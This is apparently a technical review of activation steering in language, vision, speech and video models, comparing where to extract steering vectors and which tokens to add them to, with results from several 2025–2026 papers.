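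Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, averaged activations over the passages where a behaviour occurred. They generated 500 chains of reasoning with distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o labelled the passages in which the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. For each passage, they used up to 10 tokens and included the one just before it. The model produces the first word of the passage from that preceding token's activation, which may therefore contain whatever leads the model to start backtracking. The later tokens reflect the behaviour as the model carries it out.

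Venhoff and colleagues subtracted the average over the full dataset, including the labelled passages, from the average over these tokens. If a fraction p of the full dataset shows the behaviour, the full average is p times the average with the behaviour plus 1 − p times the average without it. The subtraction therefore gives 1 − p times the ordinary difference in means. This vector points the same way as the ordinary difference but is shorter, which didn't matter because they rescaled their vectors.

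On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased those behaviours, and subtracting them reduced the behaviours. Span averages can therefore steer, but these results don't show how much of the effect comes from the preceding token and how much from the passage. Only the decision to change course might matter for backtracking, while later tokens could matter more for uncertainty, which can affect a whole sentence.

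This approach requires someone to label the spans. A label that starts a few tokens late misses the token just before the span, and because the average covers at most 10 tokens, a few misplaced ones make up a large part of it.

### Averages over a whole text

The two direct comparisons here both concern properties that run through a text, and both mostly favour averaging over the last token.

The first is about language. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* gives a model worked examples in English followed by a question in another language, and steers its activations towards that language. To build the vector, the researchers joined six question-and-answer pairs into one text, ran it through the model in both languages, averaged the activations over all tokens in each version, and subtracted. They repeated this for a whole set of such texts and averaged the differences.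 They tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematical word problems in 12 languages:

| Vector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| From the last token | 59.9% |
| Random direction, scaled to the same length | 62.4% |
| From the average over all tokens | 65.9% |

The position-averaged vector beat the last-token vector in 11 languages and tied with it in Japanese. The last-token vector did worse than a random one, so it seems to have carried little useful information about language.

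The researchers attribute the last token's weaker result to punctuation and other peculiarities of its position, but they didn't test this explanation. Another possible reason is that both versions probably ended in the same few tokens after the same English text, since the worked reasoning stayed in English and the answers were numbers. A last token straight after a Swahili sentence might have done better. The comparison shows that averaging is safer when one doesn't know where in a text the difference lies, but it may understate how much information about language a last token can carry.

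The choice of text still matters when a vector is averaged over every token. Vectors averaged over general translated sentences, instead of mathematical questions and answers, reached 62.0%, slightly below the random directions.

In the second comparison, the property is the style of a collection of texts. In *EPSVEC*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to generate synthetic texts that resemble a private collection without revealing its contents. Their vector is the average activation on real texts minus the average on texts that the model wrote with the same label, such as "positive film review". Both sets express the same sentiment, so the vector represents how real reviews differ from the model's imitations. The researchers then added random noise to the vector to protect individual reviews. A smaller value of the privacy setting, ε, gives a stronger guarantee.

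They used MAUVE to measure how closely the generated collection resembled the real one, with higher scores for a closer match. They also trained a classifier on the generated reviews and measured how accurately it identified the sentiment of real ones.

| Privacy setting | Read from | MAUVE | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 5 | All tokens | 72.3 | 84.3% |
| ε = 5 | Last token | 66.5 | 87.6% |
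| ε = 3 | All tokens | 67.8 | 84.7% |
| ε = 3 | Last token | 65.0 | 83.4% |

At ε = 5, averaging raised MAUVE from 66.5 to 72.3 but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.3 points. At ε = 3 it improved both. The differences in MAUVE are only about twice the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.7 at ε = 5 and 1.6 at ε = 3. The loss of accuracy is larger relative to the variation between runs, which was only 0.5 points with averaging at ε = 5. The choice of token mattered much less than steering itself. MAUVE was 28.6 with the same kind of prompt and no vector, so the last-token vector already provided most of the gain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prefer averaging because they found it more stable and stronger overall, which is a reasonable reading of these figures, but the advantage is modest.

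The two comparisons fit the assumption that averaging suits properties spread through a text, but neither includes a localised property that could show the opposite pattern. Both also used Llama 3.1 models of the same size. A better test would compare position-specific and position-averaged vectors in one model, using the same prompts, for both language and a concept such as fear of marriage. Until then, averaging is a sensible default for language and style, but there is much less reason to default to it for a concept that a short prefix introduces.

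### Averages over the response

When a behaviour appears in the model's response, the prompt may contain little of it, so the vector can be averaged over the response tokens alone. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) started from this kind of average in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*.

There are two ways to average over the tokens of several responses. Hiramatsu and colleagues averaged over the tokens of all responses together, so a response of 300 tokens counts three times as much as one of 100. Venhoff and colleagues averaged within each chain of reasoning first, so every chain counts equally. If the longest responses are mostly about one topic, pooling all tokens shifts the vector towards that topic.

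An average over the response also includes everything else that distinguishes the two sets. Hiramatsu and colleagues subtracted responses to general instructions from responses to biomedical questions. The resulting vector pushed the model towards a wide mixture of ideas, including mouse models, immune signalling and, once, the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. To split this mixture into separate directions, they needed many individual differences instead of one average.

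### Matching tokens before subtraction

The tokens of two responses with different lengths and wordings don't naturally correspond, so subtracting activations position by position could mean subtracting a comma's activation from a verb's. Hiramatsu and colleagues paired each activation from the biomedical set with the most similar activation from the general set, by cosine similarity, and subtracted the general activation from the biomedical one. They reasoned that an activation contains information about both the token and its context, so if the paired tokens are alike, the subtraction removes most of the token information and leaves the difference in context.

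One activation from the general set can be paired with many biomedical ones, so the researchers searched within small batches to keep a few activations from dominating the pairings. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each difference from a small number of directions. It had 16 directions and used an average of four at a time.

A little algebra shows what matching does to an ordinary steering vector. Write a_i⁺ for the N activations with the concept and a_j⁻ for those without it. The average of the matched differences is

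(1/N) Σ_i a_i⁺ − Σ_j w_j a_j⁻

where w_j is the fraction of the N activations whose partner is a_j⁻. The ordinary difference in means has the same form, but with equal weights on all the a_j⁻. For a single averaged vector, then, matching only changes how much each comparison token counts.

Pairing tokens across the two sets of responses can remove an error from the difference in means. Suppose numbers make up 10% of the tokens in the biomedical responses and 5% in the general ones. The ordinary difference in means then includes 5% of the difference between a typical number and a typical word, which has nothing to do with medicine. If every number is paired with another number, numbers have 10% of the weight on both sides and this part disappears.

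Matching could also remove some of the concept. If the general set contains a few medical answers, their tokens will be the closest partners for many biomedical tokens, and the subtraction will cancel some of the medical content. A rare technical term may have no good partner, in which case its difference still includes the word itself. Hiramatsu and colleagues did not test matching against other ways of pairing tokens, so its practical benefit is unknown. Their autoencoders could rebuild the ordinary difference in means with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, so the ordinary vector is close to a combination of directions found in the matched differences.

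### How a poor choice shows itself

Some extraction errors come from padding. Software often processes texts of different lengths together and pads the shorter ones with a filler token. If the padding comes at the end, code that reads the final position reads filler for every text but the longest. If an average includes padding and one set of texts is shorter than the other, the shorter set contributes more filler, and the vector partly encodes length. Printing the tokens at the chosen positions for a few texts is enough to catch both problems.

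Other errors come from unintended differences between the contrasted texts. If texts with the concept tend to end in an exclamation mark and the others in a full stop, a last-token vector includes the difference between the two marks. Unbalanced answer letters cause the same problem and can bias the vector towards one letter on new questions. Adding a prefix to only one side also makes its prompts longer, which a neutral prefix of equal length on the other side would control for.

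The choice of layer also matters. Venhoff and colleagues avoided early layers whose vectors correlated strongly with the embeddings of particular tokens. Such vectors mostly capture the words in the labelled passages, so steering with them may produce more of those words without more of the behaviour.

A small improvement can also be misleading. In the study of language vectors, steering raised Llama's average accuracy from 61.4% to 64.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but random vectors reached 63.4%. The researchers had searched over layers, strengths and the tokens to steer, which can turn up a setting where even a random vector helps a little. A vector should therefore outperform random ones that have gone through the same search.

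Braun and colleagues propose checking a vector without steering, by measuring the cosine similarity between each example pair's difference and the final vector. Across their 36 behaviours, vectors with higher similarity tended to have larger steering effects and move fewer questions the wrong way. They tested this only with vectors read at the answer token, so the check may not identify the best position for a given behaviour. High similarity can also come from a consistent mistake in the pairs rather than from the concept. If the matching answer is A in every pair, all the differences share a component from B to A, which raises the similarity.

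## Choosing which tokens of a text to add the vector to

A steering vector can be added to the last token of the prompt, to every token of the prompt, to the tokens the model generates, or to all of these. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a reply of 200, these options add the vector to 1, 20, 200 or 220 tokens, respectively.

| Where the vector goes | Additions | Direct effect on the first token of the reply |
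|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 1 | Yes |
| All prompt tokens | 20 | Yes |
| All generated tokens | 199 | No |
| All tokens | 219 | Yes |

The third row follows because the model computes the first token of the reply at the last token of the prompt. If code starts steering at the first generated token, the model has already chosen that token without steering. The vector doesn't need to be added at the last token of the reply, because no token comes after it.

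Researchers usually add the vector to every token, but two papers from 2026 found that adding it to between one and five tokens can often be enough, and that the model then does much better on other tasks than when every token is steered.

### How an early change reaches later tokens

If a researcher adds a vector to the last prompt token after layer 10 of a 30-layer model, layers 11 to 30 compute that token's keys and values from the altered activation. The model stores these keys and values and reuses them for the rest of the reply, so the vector affects every later token that attends to this position.

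The change also affects later tokens through the text the model writes. The altered activation shifts the probabilities for the next token, and the chosen token becomes part of the context. A reply that opens with "Sorry" will probably go on to refuse, even if later tokens don't attend to the steered position.

The layer and position determine which of these routes is available. No attention follows the last layer, so a vector added there can act only by changing the next token. In the middle of a prompt, the next token is already given, so a vector added there can act only through attention. A vector added after the last layer in the middle of a prompt therefore has no effect.

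Steering a single token shifts its key relative to the others, which may make later tokens attend to it much more or much less than before. A shift shared by every key mostly cancels in the softmax.

### Replacing a prompt token with a steered token

A written instruction affects the reply by the same two routes. Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked in *One Token Can Be Enough* when steering an existing token can have the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. For example, one could append the word "politely" to a request, or leave the request unchanged and add a vector r to its last token.

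Their single-token theorem concerns one attention head in one layer, attending from one later position with query q. With the longer prompt, the head attends to the original last token t and the extra token p. With steering, it attends only to t, which has the vector r added to it. The theorem is that if some direction changes t's score for this query without changing t's value, then some r makes the head's output exactly the same in both cases.

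The proof constructs r. Write a_t and a_p for the exponentiated attention scores of the two tokens, and v_t and v_p for their values. The steered token has to do the work of both, so it needs the weight a' and value v' given by

a' = a_t + a_p

v' = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

For example, let a_t = 3, a_p = 1, v_t = (2, 0) and v_p = (2, 4). The steered token then needs a weight of 4 and a value of (2, 1). It contributes 4 × (2, 1) = (8, 4) to the weighted sum, which equals 3 × (2, 0) + 1 × (2, 4). The other tokens contribute the same in both cases, so the outputs agree. The vector r must therefore move the value a quarter of the way from v_t to v_p and raise the attention score by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Moving the value usually changes the score by a different amount, and the direction that the theorem assumes makes up the difference.

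The theorem assumes that the query and all the activations the head reads stay fixed, apart from the change itself. In a running model, a change in one layer alters the queries and keys of later layers, and soon the text as well, so a match in one head doesn't guarantee the same reply. The proof also leaves out normalisation and position encoding. A real layer has many heads, which all receive the same r, and there may be no r that satisfies all of them exactly.

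The match still holds if the query changes in a direction perpendicular to both the difference between the keys of p and t and the shift that r causes in the key of t. A query of 128 numbers can therefore vary in at least 126 dimensions without breaking the match. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the set of queries that preserve the match. Longer prompts and additional steered tokens add more directions to which the change must be perpendicular. Zhu and Zhu measured the errors in the real attention of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 100 examples, and the errors tended to grow with both prompt length and the number of steered tokens. Steering more tokens is therefore not a way to imitate a prompt more faithfully.

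The constructed r depends on the prompt, the context and the query, so it isn't a reusable steering vector. Zhu and Zhu used an ordinary difference-in-means vector in their behavioural experiments. Its cosine similarity with the constructed vector was positive at the layers they tested. They describe the two as highly correlated in the main text but only partially aligned in the appendix. The theorem gives a reason to try short steering, but it doesn't explain the results that follow.

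### The strength at which one token stands in for many

If one token is to replace many, it needs a larger addition. Let S be the set of tokens that a researcher would otherwise steer at strength λ, let j be the one token to keep, and let a_i be the exponentiated attention score of token i before steering. Zhu and Zhu derive the strength

β* = λ · Σ_{i∈S} a_i / a_j

Each steered token contributes its added value in proportion to the attention it receives. If steering didn't change the attention weights, adding the vector at token j with strength β* would contribute the same total as adding it at every token in S with strength λ.

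| Tokens steered at strength λ | Token kept | β* |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with 1/4 and 3/4 of the attention | The one with 1/4 | 4λ |
| Two, with 1/4 and 3/4 of the attention | The one with 3/4 | 1.33λ |
| Many, with 60% of the attention in total | One with 5% | 12λ |
| 128, with equal attention | Any one | 128λ |

The scores and β* both depend on which later token is attending. When the vector is added throughout the reply, the 10th token of the reply draws on 10 steered positions and the 100th draws on 100. If attention were equal, β* would rise from 10λ at the 10th token to 100λ at the 100th, so a single fixed strength couldn't match both.

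Steering also changes the attention weights, which introduces an error. Zhu and Zhu prove that this error is at most proportional to the change that r causes in the attention score, so it vanishes if r doesn't change the score. But their bound also contains the term λ² + β², which makes the guarantee weakest when one token has to replace many. With λ = 0.1 and 128 equally attended tokens, for example, β* is 12.8, and its square is about 164, compared with 0.01 for λ².

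The formula did better in practice than this bound might suggest. The researchers compared steering 128 tokens of OLMo 3 7B at a strength of 0.1 with steering one token at various strengths. Among the strengths they tried, β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output. However, they didn't use the formula to choose strengths for controlling behaviour, because repeated additions change later activations in ways it ignores, and imitating steering throughout perfectly might also reproduce its harm to the model's abilities.

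### Short steering against steering throughout

Zhu and Zhu tested short steering on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, replying with positive sentiment, replying politely, ending a maths solution with the answer in a LaTeX box, and ending one with the answer in plain text.

They computed every vector from activations at the last prompt token. For the first three tasks, they took the difference in mean activation between 100 sentences with the property and 100 without it. For the two formats, they compared the same 50 problems with and without a formatting instruction. They then steered the last prompt token alone, that token plus the first four tokens of the reply, or that token plus the whole reply. Besides adding the vector, they tried COAST, which turns the activation to a chosen angle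 with the vector without changing the activation's length.

To see how much steering reduced accuracy, they measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, for the first three tasks, and the accuracy of the maths answers for the two formats. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering throughout, and lost less accuracy. Steering a single token generally preserved the most accuracy, while steering five gave stronger control but lost somewhat more accuracy. Steering throughout gave the strongest control in some cases.

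On OLMo 3 7B, the researchers also varied the length and strength of steering towards refusal. Steering beyond a short opening of the reply added a little safety and lowered exam accuracy further. A higher strength partly made up for steering only one token. Using a higher strength throughout the reply added little safety and greatly reduced accuracy. Policies that reduced the strength gradually, or adjusted it at each token, gave more control in several settings but didn't consistently improve both control and accuracy.

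Written instructions did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that tendency.

The formatting results are the best evidence that steering has a lasting effect. Steering stopped at or near the start of the reply, and the model then reasoned through the problem before writing its final line. The judge looked only at the format of that line, which the brief steering still changed. The refusal results are weaker evidence, because the first word of a reply can determine whether the model refuses.

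The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. For plain addition, the researchers chose between strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of an activation. If steering throughout works best at 0.3, they would have missed that strength and made short steering look better than it is relative to steering throughout. They also used only 50 examples to pick the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's original accuracy. The broad pattern also held for COAST, where the candidate angles were 20 degrees apart, so the coarse strengths are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

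Zhu and Zhu say their theorem doesn't imply that prompting and steering are equivalent when a model writes freely. Their experiments also don't show why the effect lasts after steering stops. The cause could be a lasting change in the model's internal state or the text written under steering. They add that how long to steer depends on the task, and that longer replies and tasks needing control at several stages still need testing. For example, a story that has to turn sad halfway through might need steering at that point.

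### When the first token does most of the work

One way to separate the two routes is to give an unsteered model the text that steering would have produced. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* did this with a single token. It trained steering vectors one at a time, each for one layer, with reinforcement learning on maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one.

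This vector can't act through attention, so it can only change which tokens the model writes. Across 1,000 prompts, its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first token of the reply. Appending "To" to each prompt without using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

The vector was added at every token but mainly affected the first, which the softmax can explain. Suppose the vector adds 2 to the score of "To" and leaves the other scores unchanged. This multiplies the odds of "To" by e², or about 7.4. At the start of a reply, where "To" might have a probability of 20%, the vector raises it to 65%, but in the middle of an equation, where it might have a probability of 0.01%, the vector raises it to only 0.07%.

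The later effects are small at each token, but they can add up over a long solution. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" at the start of the reply. Appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector when the model always chose its most likely next token. The paper's explanation is that the vector can't adapt to its position, so it also disturbs later steps. Adding it only at the last prompt token would avoid this.

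These results show that text alone can produce most of the effect of a last-layer vector. They are weaker evidence about the middle layers, where people usually steer, because a vector there can also act through attention. The same test would work for final-answer formatting if an unsteered model continued from the first few tokens of a steered reply and its last line were checked for the steered format.

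### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors specifically for use on the prompt. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they used 72 instructions and responses that included the concept. They trained the vector and its strength together so that adding the vector at the chosen tokens made such responses likely. This removes the need to search for a strength for each new vector.

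The first comparison of positions used ten concepts per model and prompts that averaged 13 to 21 tokens. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that fails on any of them gets a low overall score. The table gives the overall score, with the concept score in brackets.

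| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

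Steering the whole prompt made the concept strongest in the response but gave a poor overall score. One likely reason is that the vector also alters the model's representation of the instruction, which leaves less information about what the user wanted. Steering four tokens at the two ends of the prompt gave the best overall score on every model. The two scores in a cell may come from different training settings, because the researchers picked the best setting for each score separately.

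They then trained vectors for 500 concepts on each Gemma model and 100 on Qwen, and measured the damage to other abilities for 50 concepts. These are the results for their better training objective:

| Measure | Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, short prompts | Prompt and reply | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
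| Arithmetic accuracy | None | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| | Prompt and reply | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| | Four prompt tokens | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Overall score, long prompts | Prompt and reply | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.08 |

Steering four tokens improved the overall score only slightly on the Gemma models, but it greatly improved arithmetic. A vector added throughout a calculation disturbs every step, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the task itself, which requires the model to bring an unrelated concept into its solution. Asking for the concept in the prompt also lowered arithmetic accuracy, to 61.0% on the smallest model and 93.4% on the largest.

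With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the four-token vectors steered the two Gemma models much less well than vectors added everywhere. The β* formula suggests a reason. If attention were equal across tokens, four tokens would receive 20% of it in a 20-token prompt but only 0.4% in a 1,000-token prompt. But real attention is far from equal, and the four-token vectors kept their advantage on Qwen, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the Gemma result.

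Steering throughout was also the most resistant to users asking the model to avoid the concept. This could justify the loss of accuracy where resisting contrary instructions matters more.

Bao and colleagues warn against adding a vector made for all tokens to only a few, because the best directions for the two uses differ. Zhu and Zhu nevertheless succeeded in adding an ordinary difference in means to a single token. But they read their vectors at the last prompt token and added them at the same kind of token, so the direction didn't have to transfer to ordinary words. They also retuned the strength, and steering towards politeness or refusal may need a less detailed vector than steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone with an existing vector can test it at the last prompt token with little effort before training a new one.

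### Steering the examples in a prompt

Some prompts have parts that serve different purposes, and a vector may suit only one of them. In the multilingual prompts of *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, the worked examples are in English but the question is in another language. Adding the language vector to the examples makes them more like the question, while adding it to the question shifts text that is already in the right language.

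| Tokens steered in Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| The worked examples | 64.8% |
| The single token after the examples | 63.2% |
| The question | 63.9% |
| The whole prompt | 63.7% |

Steering the examples gave the highest average accuracy, as this reasoning predicts, but the differences between positions were small. The test had 84 questions in each of 12 languages, and steering the examples produced about nine more correct answers out of 1,008 than steering the question. The best position also varied by language. For German, steering the examples raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.0%, while steering the whole prompt lowered it to 64.3%. For French, steering the whole prompt worked best.

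Steering only the token after the examples gave more than half of the gain from steering all of them. This fits the other evidence for short steering only loosely, because random directions reached 62.4%.

### The right vector at the wrong token

A steering vector can point in the right direction and still fail because it is added at a token that the model doesn't use for that purpose. Wang and Xu (2026) tested this in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* by asking ten vision-language models which quarter of an image, such as the top left, contained a named object. They averaged the activations at the object's name for each quarter and subtracted one average from another. They then added five times this difference to steer the answer from the true quarter to a chosen wrong one.

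Adding the vector at the object's name made the chosen answer 8 to 33 percentage points more common than adding a random vector of the same length did. Adding it at another content word in the question changed the rate by between −1.7 and +0.6 points in the nine models with listed results. A vector for the wrong axis, such as left–right instead of top–bottom, had little effect even at the object's name.

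The other words did badly at the layer where the object's name worked best, but the best token to steer can change with depth. In InternVL3-8B, on a second set of images, steering the object's name worked best at layer 12, with an effect of 11 points. At layer 20, adding the same kind of vector to the last prompt token had an effect of 46 points. This would make sense if attention moves information about the object's location from its name to the end of the prompt between those layers. Janus-Pro-7B didn't follow this pattern, and the vector at the last token pushed its answers on those images away from the target.

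Steering at the object's name also affected answers that came much later. When the prompt told the models to think step by step, this steering had almost no immediate effect on the choice of answer in eight of the ten models. But when Wang and Xu let the models write up to 128 tokens, the same steering lowered final accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three models that could still do the task. In those three, it made the targeted wrong answer only 6 to 12 points more common than a random vector did, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect general disruption.

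Speech gives an even sharper contrast. VoxCPM2 is a text-to-speech model that copies a voice from a reference recording. In *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to change its voice from one speaker to another in 60 ordered pairs drawn from 30 speakers. They subtracted the first speaker's activations from the second's at each position and added the resulting per-position field in one layer of an eight-layer part of the model. They counted an attempt as a success if the voice moved towards the second speaker and ended closer to that speaker than to the first.

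| Positions changed | First layer | Fourth layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference recording | 60 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Last position in the sequence | 1 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 7 of 60 |

Changes to the text and separator tokens in the first layer also succeeded in at most one pair. All these changes had the same total size, which puts the last position at a disadvantage, because one token alone receives a change ten times as long as each token would if the change were spread evenly over 100. This may partly explain why changes at the last position made the speech harder to understand, adding about 10 to 13 word errors per 100 words. Changes to the reference recording in the first layer caused no such increase, and listeners rated the speech only 0.12 points less natural on a scale from −3 to +3.

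Adding the vector to the reference tokens fails in the last layer because the part of the model that produces the sound reads only the last position, and no attention remains to carry the change to it. After the first layer, seven more rounds of attention can do so. A probe could still identify the speaker from the reference tokens in the last layer with 97% accuracy, so a probe can succeed at a position where steering can't work.

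Even early changes fail if the model has another source for the same information. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on dots.tts, a speech model that also sends a summary of the speaker's voice directly to its sound generator. Changing the activations at the reference tokens moved the voice away from the first speaker but did not produce the second speaker's voice in any of the three layers they tried. Removing the summary cut the similarity to the first speaker from 0.849 to 0.006. Changing the voice in such a model would require changing both the summary and the activations.

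## One vector per patch or one for the whole image or video

An image or video model denoises all its patches together, so it has no last prompt token to steer and no first word that helps determine the rest. A researcher can add the same vector to every patch or give each patch its own. Kneifl and colleagues tried both to reverse the direction of a ball rolling across a floor. Separate vectors reversed the ball in 31% to 45% of clips, while a single shared vector ruined the video before the ball changed course. However, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* reports that vectors that were the same at every position reproduced at least 90% of the gains six image models had made from reinforcement learning. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments differ in much more than the number of vectors.

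### Where a video model stores motion

Kneifl and colleagues rendered their clips with a physics simulator, so they knew the exact speed, direction and gravity in each one. They made 200 clips of each of three scenes: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying in an arc. Each clip lasts about three seconds, and the balls vary in colour, size and starting conditions. The researchers used the largest open versions of three video models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, which generate a clip from a first frame and a text prompt. To record activations, they compressed a simulated clip, mixed it with noise, and ran the model for one denoising step.

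Their probes use ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Most of the probes take as input an average over either all patches or a disk around the object. The disk covers only 1% to 2% of the patches. The table gives scores for Wan 2.1 when signal and noise were equally strong. A score of 1 means perfect predictions on new clips, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

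| Quantity | Average over all patches | Average over the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Direction of a rolling ball | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Mass of a rolling ball | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gravity acting on a flying ball | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Launch angle of a flying ball | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Averaging over the whole clip destroyed most of the information about gravity, which the small disk preserved. It did not reduce the information about mass, perhaps because mass in these scenes depends on the ball's size, and the overall average reflects how many patches the ball covers. Total momentum, which is a property of the scene rather than of one ball, was slightly easier to read from the whole clip.

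A disk of the same size on the other side of the frame gave worse predictions, so the advantage comes from the ball's location and not just from averaging over fewer patches.

The ball's patches also hold information from more than one moment. A single frame doesn't show the strength of gravity, but probes on the ball's patches in a single time slice scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for gravity across the three models. Probes on the compressed clip itself scored only 0.07 to 0.12 at the same place, so attention must have gathered the information from other frames and stored it at the ball. Averaging should work less well for these generators than for the video encoders of Joseph and colleagues, which spread information about a ball's direction across the frame.

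### How a probe becomes a field

A probe on the average activation has one weight vector, w. For a clip with n patches, it predicts

w·(h_1 + … + h_n)/n + b

where b is a constant. A full-resolution probe skips the averaging and has a weight vector for every patch:

w_1·h_1 + … + w_n·h_n + b

Kneifl and colleagues made a steering field by training a full-resolution probe to predict the ball's direction and using its weights for patch s, w_s, as that patch's steering vector. The averaged probe is the special case in which every w_s equals w/n.

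The full-resolution probe has far more weights than there are training clips. Ridge regression can handle this because the weights it learns are a weighted sum of the clips' activations, once these are centred and scaled. Under a strong penalty, each clip's coefficient in that sum is roughly proportional to how far its ball heads right or left of the average. The field is then close to the difference in mean activations between clips where the ball rolls right and clips where it rolls left.

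Such a field also encodes the ball's position, because late in a clip the two groups of balls are on opposite sides of the frame. The field might turn the ball by changing the model's representation of motion, or by making the model draw a ball on the right in later frames. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, the field depends much more on the scene's layout.

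Kneifl and colleagues rotated the activations towards the field instead of adding it:

h_s ← [sin((1−α)θ) h_s + sin(αθ) w_s] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between h_s and w_s, and α is the fraction of that angle to turn. For Wan 2.1, α was 0.275. If the two vectors are perpendicular, this turns the activation by about 25 degrees. If they also both have length 1, the result is 0.91h_s + 0.42w_s.

### Turning the ball round

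The researchers generated new clips from a prompt in which a purple ball on a wooden floor leaves by the left or right edge. They selected 52 seeds (random starting noises) for which the ball rolled left without steering. They then regenerated these clips with the rightward field, applied in one layer and only for the first 10 of 40 denoising steps. Software tracked the ball in each result and classified its path as left, right or unclear.

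| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls right with the field | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Ball rolls right with a prompt that says "right" | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Ball rolls right with the field reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball still rolls left with the field reversed | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The field clearly did better than the prompt in CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. In Wan 2.1 the difference amounts to about eight clips, which could be chance. (Some of the rates, such as 45% and 1.7%, don't match any whole number of clips out of 52, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

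The reversed field is a useful check because a ball that already rolls left should keep doing so. None of the balls turned right, but many no longer had a clear leftward path. In Open-Sora 2.0, the software classified the ball as still rolling left in only a third of the clips, and the rest had a vertical, ambiguous or unreliable track. A push of this size evidently does considerable damage even when it matches the existing motion.

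This damage leaves open another explanation for some of the successes. The neutral prompt allowed either direction, so any disturbance that made the model pick a direction again could have sent some balls to the right. The reversed field can't rule this out because it pushes balls to the left as well as disturbing the model. A random field of the same strength would be a better test.

Kneifl and colleagues managed to steer only direction. For the other quantities, they had too few clips to train a usable field, and vectors from averaged activations didn't steer.

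### Why the shared vector failed

For comparison, Kneifl and colleagues trained a probe on activations averaged over the whole clip and rotated every patch towards the probe's single weight vector. At low strengths, the ball turned no more often than expected by chance. At higher strengths, the picture smeared, panned as a whole or collapsed before the ball reversed. They give no success rates for these attempts, so we can't tell how close the best one came.

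They attribute this to the same problem as in the 30-patch example. The ball covers only a handful of patches, so strengthening the shared vector mostly affects the background. When they measured a difference in activations between motions, the average kept about 3% of the signal.

The 3% figure is good evidence that the signal is concentrated, but it doesn't describe the failed vector directly, because that vector came from a separate probe on averaged activations and not from averaging the successful field. The same kind of probe read the ball's direction with a score of 0.85, so a property can be easy to read from averaged activations even when the probe's vector is useless for steering.

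The rotation also complicates the explanation. The formula is a true rotation only if h_s and w_s have equal lengths, so the code presumably rescales one of them. If so, a background patch would rotate as far as a patch on the ball, even if its own vector were tiny and mostly noise. The field must then have worked by pushing the background in directions that disrupted the model less, rather than by leaving it alone.

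Kneifl and colleagues say another possible cause is that a uniform push disturbs the few exceptionally large activations in video models. They also suggest steering only the patches around the ball, which would directly test their main explanation. They didn't try this because the ball's future path is unknown while the model is still generating the video.

### One set of vectors for every image

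Reinforcement learning can improve an image model after its main training. The model generates images, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. The resulting weight changes affect each patch and prompt differently. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* examines how much of the improvement would remain if that effect were the same everywhere.

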